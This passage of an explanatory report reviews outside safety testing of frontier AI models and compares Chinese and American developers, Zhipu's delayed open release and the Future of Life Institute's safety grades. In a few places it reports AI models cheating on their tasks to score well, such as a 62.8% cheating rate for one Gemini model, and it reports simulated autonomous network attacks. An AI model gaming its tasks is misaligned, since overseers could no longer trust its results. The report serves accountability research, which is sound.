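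CAISI is not a neutral examiner of Chinese companies, and its announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation reads partly as promotion for their American competitors. It found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI also criticised the models for censorship, which Chinese rules require. None of this makes the refusal rates wrong. Because the weights are public, anyone who doubts those rates can repeat the tests, whereas nobody outside the government can repeat CAISI's tests of unreleased American models.

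Later reports show Chinese models improving. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, CAISI judged Moonshot's model the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

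UK AISI found a smaller gap in hacking ability (described in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack.

In July 2026, the American and British institutes published joint results on Moonshot's Kimi K3. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network after testers gave it initial access. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models did so in 6 and 7 of 10. NIST (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because it had no active defenders, did not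 penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route to the target.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and that they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare what the models can do and understate how much more help an ordinary attacker would get from Kimi K3 than from the American models.

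Moonshot released the weights after this test. If the institutes had found something alarming, they could have warned Moonshot or the public, but they had no power to delay the release the way the US government delayed GPT-5.6.

Chinese organisations also test these models. Concordia AI launched a risk monitor in 2025 that covers 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* lists the monitor's four subjects as hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The monitor repeatedly tests both what models can do and how safely they behave.

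In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its monitor in July, so part of the increase may come from changes in the tests.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, runs its own risk tests. In the first round, in 2025, no model crossed any of the laboratory's "red lines" for intolerable risk. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the tests in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. AI Frontiers describes this work as a significant step for China, though still far behind comparable work in the United States and Britain. The laboratory used testing software written by UK AISI, which makes its methods easier for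 foreigners to compare with their own.

### What open weights can and cannot verify

Open weights give an evaluator white-box access and the freedom to publish everything, without a contract or redactions. Another researcher can repeat the work years later on exactly the same model. Apollo Research's staff at OpenAI will see more of the company than an evaluator working only from open weights, but will have less freedom to report what they find.

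| A developer's claim | Can the weights check it? | What else an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack | Yes, as far as any test can | Computing power and good tests |
| The model's own safeguards hold | Yes | Access to the company's service, to test its extra filters |
| Training did not reward deception | Only indirectly | Training data, scoring records and earlier checkpoints |
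| Staff would notice if the model misbehaved inside the company | No | Logs, monitoring systems and interviews |
| The company's app runs the published model | Partly | Access to its servers, or proof from secure hardware |

The last claim matters because many people use a company's app rather than run the model themselves. Scientific American notes that Moonshot can keep selling access to Kimi K3 while other companies host the same weights. Someone who tests the downloaded model and then recommends Moonshot's own service assumes that the service runs the same weights.

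An outsider could send the same prompts to Moonshot's hosted service and to a copy of its published weights, then compare the answers. A large difference would be suspicious, though it might have a harmless explanation, such as extra instructions or a compressed copy that costs less to run. A close match would be reassuring only about the prompts tested, and the company could change the model afterwards. Secure hardware like that in Google's double-blind pilot could in principle give better proof by signing a fingerprint of the weights the service was running.

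Model size limits who can do this work. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary university computer has. A government institute can run a model this large, but a graduate student would probably have to rent it from a hosting company and accept its restrictions.

Outside testers also usually get open weights too late to influence the decision to publish them. They then have ample access to check claims about dangerous capabilities, but the developer cannot take the model back once thousands of people have a copy, whatever the testers find.

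### Zhipu's two-week delay

In August 2026, Zhipu announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, Zhipu was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, which relayed his comment from Reuters, also describes a public ledger in which Zhipu recorded 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers can confirm whether the vulnerabilities are real, so the ledger gives outsiders evidence of the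 model's ability to find them.

Zhipu's model page, *GLM-5.3*, calls the hacking skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. "Emergent" is a little misleading because, as Axios reports, Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The speed of improvement may still have surprised the company.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with the partners. Outsiders therefore tested the model before the most important decision about it, the release of its weights. But Zhipu chose the partners and announced the length of the delay before the tests were finished. Two weeks is also about half the time the EU Code gives as an example of adequate. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough skill could try to remove the safeguards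 that Zhipu had spent those weeks improving.

Other companies have made smaller changes. Concordia's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department, that DeepSeek was working on the problem of agents that cheat to score well on their tasks, and that Kimi restricted offensive hacking. None of these changes involves an outside evaluator. The tests Apollo Research lists as done for system cards include none of a Chinese model.

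According to Axios, Zhipu also returned the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which includes questions about outside testing before release and about internal use, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already noted that Zhipu was sharing more about how it assessed risks. The index's reviewers also complained that external reviewers across the industry were not truly independent.

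### Whether the weights will stay open

Outsiders could lose much of this access if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models. Moonshot staff told a visitor in May that the company's researchers favoured open weights while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. ByteDance already publishes some models and keeps others closed.

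The Chinese government may take over some of developers' decisions about who can access their models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release. Beijing later announced draft export controls, though Concordia's newsletter argued in late October that these would not end the release of open-weight models.

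Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* describes a possible compromise in which frontier models would go through a security review and the most sensitive ones would stay inside China. Such a review could fill the largest gap in the current approval process, which focuses on chatbot output. But foreign evaluators could be worse off, because they would lose models they can examine themselves and might get only the government's assurance that someone else had examined them.

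So far, the Chinese government has allowed developers to release their strongest models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That is a fair inference about what officials decided, but it does not show how carefully anyone tested the models before release.

### Two readings of the record

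In the critical view, Chinese developers disclose very little about severe risks, and neither the industry pledge nor the government's secret testing makes up for this. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against treating the pledge as evidence that China and the West now mean the same thing by AI safety. The warning seems right, because the approval process counts politically unacceptable answers as safety failures.

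The other reading is that Western trackers look for the kinds of documents Western companies publish. A reader who relies on English sources will find that Alibaba has no safety framework, but may miss a disclosure to CAICT or a failed test in a Chinese report. A developer scored on frameworks and system cards also gets little credit for letting outsiders examine its model. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, made a similar complaint to Axios about the Future of Life Institute's index, arguing that open, "independently scrutinized models" are a check on a few companies deciding what is safe.

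The complaint about language is only partly valid, because the industry pledge is available in English and has the same weaknesses in both languages. The institute also took the Chinese state into account. Its panel included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and it wrote in its report that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. If anything, the companies received credit for rules they had to follow.

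Outsiders have been able to test DeepSeek's and Zhipu's open-weight models for hacking more freely than any closed American model, and to publish embarrassing results without asking permission. But they know almost nothing about how these companies use their models internally. Zhipu's partners had access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before the company released the weights, and its own engineers must have had access for longer.

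## Scorecards that rank the developers

Outside evaluators have seen far more of some developers than of others, so their findings are hard to compare. Researchers who compile scorecards ask the same questions about every company and answer them mostly from public documents. The main scorecard for safety is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. In the summer 2026 edition no company did better than a C+, and three failed.

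### How the institute produces the grades

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its scorecard in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

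The institute's staff choose the indicators and gather the evidence. They used system cards, policies, research papers and press reports up to 3 June 2026, and companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

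A B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. (In one passage the institute calls it a C+, but its table has a C.)

### The grades of summer 2026

The table adds the grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered summer survey | What the reviewers singled out |
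|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes | The most detailed safety framework, but a weaker pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes | Broad risk assessment, but executives can overrule the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes | Sound security planning, but no clear authority to halt a release |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Strong analysis of threats, but a record of suppressing dissent |
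| Zhipu | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes | More open than other Chinese developers, but no framework |
| Alibaba | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No | Better benchmark results than expected, but no framework |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No | Poor benchmark results and little else to assess |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) | No | Leaders who play down the risks of frontier AI |

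Anthropic scored highest in five domains and OpenAI in risk assessment. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+.

Small gaps in the table mean very little. Zhipu and Alibaba are 0.01 apart, and OpenAI lost its C+ when its score fell by 0.03. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the seven experts broadly agreed or sharply disagreed.

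### Outside testing and internal use

One indicator measures whether independent experts have checked a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities and its interpretation of the results. The institute found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies. This is somewhat harsh on Anthropic, because METR had already published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But those reviews concerned earlier models, and the institute tied this indicator to each company's flagship model at the time, which for Anthropic was Claude Opus 4.7.

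Another indicator covers outside testing before public release. The table shows what the institute learned from system cards and the survey.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Access | Tests finished before broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and others | Up to three weeks, with a version trained without refusals | No |
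| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Unreleased checkpoints and the full chain of thought | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Up to three weeks, with safety filters off | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Irregular, SecureBio and others | A version trained without refusals | Yes |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | None | None | Not applicable |
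| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral | None disclosed | None disclosed | Not disclosed |

OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, partly because of its range of testers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+. OpenAI and Anthropic had each received a B in winter.

OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after a period of broad internal use, so the testing came late as a check on whether the model was safe to use inside the company. The institute's main text calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing, but the appendix shows that Meta did too, and Meta's answer was better. The main text should have credited Meta, though nobody outside Meta seems to have confirmed its answer.

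Companies also gave the survey some information they had not volunteered elsewhere. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro did not name its testers, but the institute could name three for the next version. Google pays its testers and has the final say over what its model cards include about their work. OpenAI has the same control over its system cards, but reported no financial ties to CAISI, UK AISI or METR.

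Zhipu answered the institute's survey and disclosed that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Its grade for risk assessment fell from D+ to F, the same grade that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral got without answering.

The institute treats METR inconsistently. It lists METR among OpenAI's testers, while noting that METR's work did not directly concern GPT-5.5. It does not list METR for Anthropic, Google or Meta, although METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered all four companies. The index also mostly leaves out companies' internal use of their models. Its indicator on dangerous-capability tests covers only public releases because companies disclose too little about internal ones.

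### The weakened pledges to pause

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider it, depending on competitors' actions. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backtracked too.

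This finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Whether the changes are bad is more debatable. A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor, and a pledge it would never keep is worth little. But if every company waits for the others, none has to stop first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries stop at the same time and on verifiable terms.

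Conditional pledges are also harder to verify. An evaluator inside Anthropic could find out whether the company had halted a training run, but if it had not, the evaluator would need to know what competitors were doing to judge whether Anthropic had broken its promise.

Axios published no reply from the four companies about their pledges. The only company that it quoted was Mistral, which was defending open models.

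The finding did not consistently lower grades. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. The reviewers may have given Anthropic more credit for detail and for its plans for outside review than they took away for the weaker pledge. Readers cannot check this because the reviewers set their own weights.

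### Who rose and who fell

Meta climbed from sixth to fourth between the two editions, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not respond to the survey. By summer, Meta had responded and xAI had not.

Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If the reviewers weighted those indicators equally, answering could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07. Meta gained 0.22 and xAI lost 0.52, so this credit would be too small to account for either change. The answers can also affect scores indirectly by giving reviewers evidence on outside testing and whistleblowing that may not be available elsewhere.

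Meta had also published its long report on Muse Spark between the editions. The institute used xAI's card for Grok 4.1 as evidence on its risk assessment, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 in April, before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The newer card might have helped xAI.

The Future of Life Institute changed its method somewhat between the winter and summer editions. The winter edition had 35 indicators and eight reviewers. For summer, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms category. Two reviewers left and one joined. The institute also asked more in its survey about evaluators' financial ties to the companies.

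The new indicators do not explain the two largest changes in rank, those of Meta and xAI. xAI already had an F for current harms in winter, and Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D- while its overall score rose. Their changes in rank therefore probably reflect differences in what the companies did or disclosed. The small declines at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily come from the change of reviewers.

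### The institute as a campaigner

The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for stricter control of AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Kulp that he wanted "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it. In October 2025 the institute gathered signatures for a statement against developing superintelligence. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, which measures agreement with the institute's politics more than safety.

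The Future of Life Institute has taken some precautions. Outside experts decide the grades, and the institute says they are volunteers it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence they used, so a company can point to a specific error.

These precautions make it harder for the institute's staff to alter a grade, but the staff still choose the questions and the reviewers. Several panel members are known for their concern about advanced AI. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger started the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute lists no panel member who works for an AI developer, which avoids one bias but leaves fewer people to argue for the companies.

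A worried panel would probably mark every company down, which would affect the letter grades more than the ranking. But indicators that favour companies sharing the institute's policy views can affect the ranking too. Anthropic gained credit for its generally positive approach to safety regulation, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost some for resisting it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

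*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they had disclosed particular facts, such as the sources of their training data or the energy used in training, so a company can score well by openly describing poor practices.

IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's three editions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Yet IBM never published the kind of safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

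Eight companies appear in both indexes. The table ranks them against one another only.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 |

The two rankings mostly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship), though eight companies are too few for a precise comparison. This is some reassurance that the institute's politics did not determine its ranking, but it could also mean that both indexes largely measure how much companies publish.

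DeepSeek is the biggest exception. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave it a transparency score of 32, ahead of Meta and well ahead of xAI's 14. DeepSeek discloses a fair amount about how it builds its models, but it had not published the risk assessments and safety framework that the institute's reviewers wanted.

Two of the transparency indicators cover outside evaluation, giving companies points for disclosing who tested a model before release and whom they hired to assess its risks. As in the study of the White House commitments, a company gets the points no matter how little its evaluators saw.

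The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall comes from stricter indicators, so it does not prove that companies became more secretive. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports tended to score higher. However, Anthropic scored higher than Google, OpenAI and Meta, even though the researchers had to compile its report and the other three wrote their own.

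### What a company grade leaves out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling poor safety practices from poor disclosure. The index therefore mostly compares companies' claims and does little to verify them. The main exception is current harms, where the reviewers see results from four outside benchmarks that test the models themselves.

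Two newer measures test models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The security start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker in early December 2026 that tests models as autonomous agents. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst.

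A single grade for Google DeepMind cannot convey how much its models differ. In Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gemini 4 Neon cheated on tasks in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Company grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer grades in June 2026, before the most serious recent failure (the Hugging Face break-in) and before outside evaluators got their deepest access, working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

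The institute says it aims to put pressure on companies' reputations. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. Meta's decision to answer it fits that claim, but xAI has stopped answering, which suggests that the pressure does not work on every company.

### Promises kept and overall practice

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments ranked OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first. The two studies cover different years, but their rankings could differ even for the same period because Wang and colleagues scored companies on particular promises, while the institute's reviewers judged their safety practices as a whole.

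Suppose Company A promises only to publish a system card, and does so. Company B makes ten promises, including outside testing and a limit on dangerous capabilities, and keeps eight. Company A has kept 100% of its promises and Company B 80%, but Company B almost certainly has the better safety practices.

If Company B withdraws the two promises it failed to keep, its score also rises to 100%, although it is no safer. A researcher can avoid this by scoring the original promises, as Wang and colleagues did with a fixed list from 2023. The institute's reviewers can also mark a company down for weakening a promise, as some wanted to do over the pledges to pause.

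Wang and colleagues also could not score xAI, because their study graded companies on the White House commitments and xAI did not sign them. The institute could still give xAI an F.
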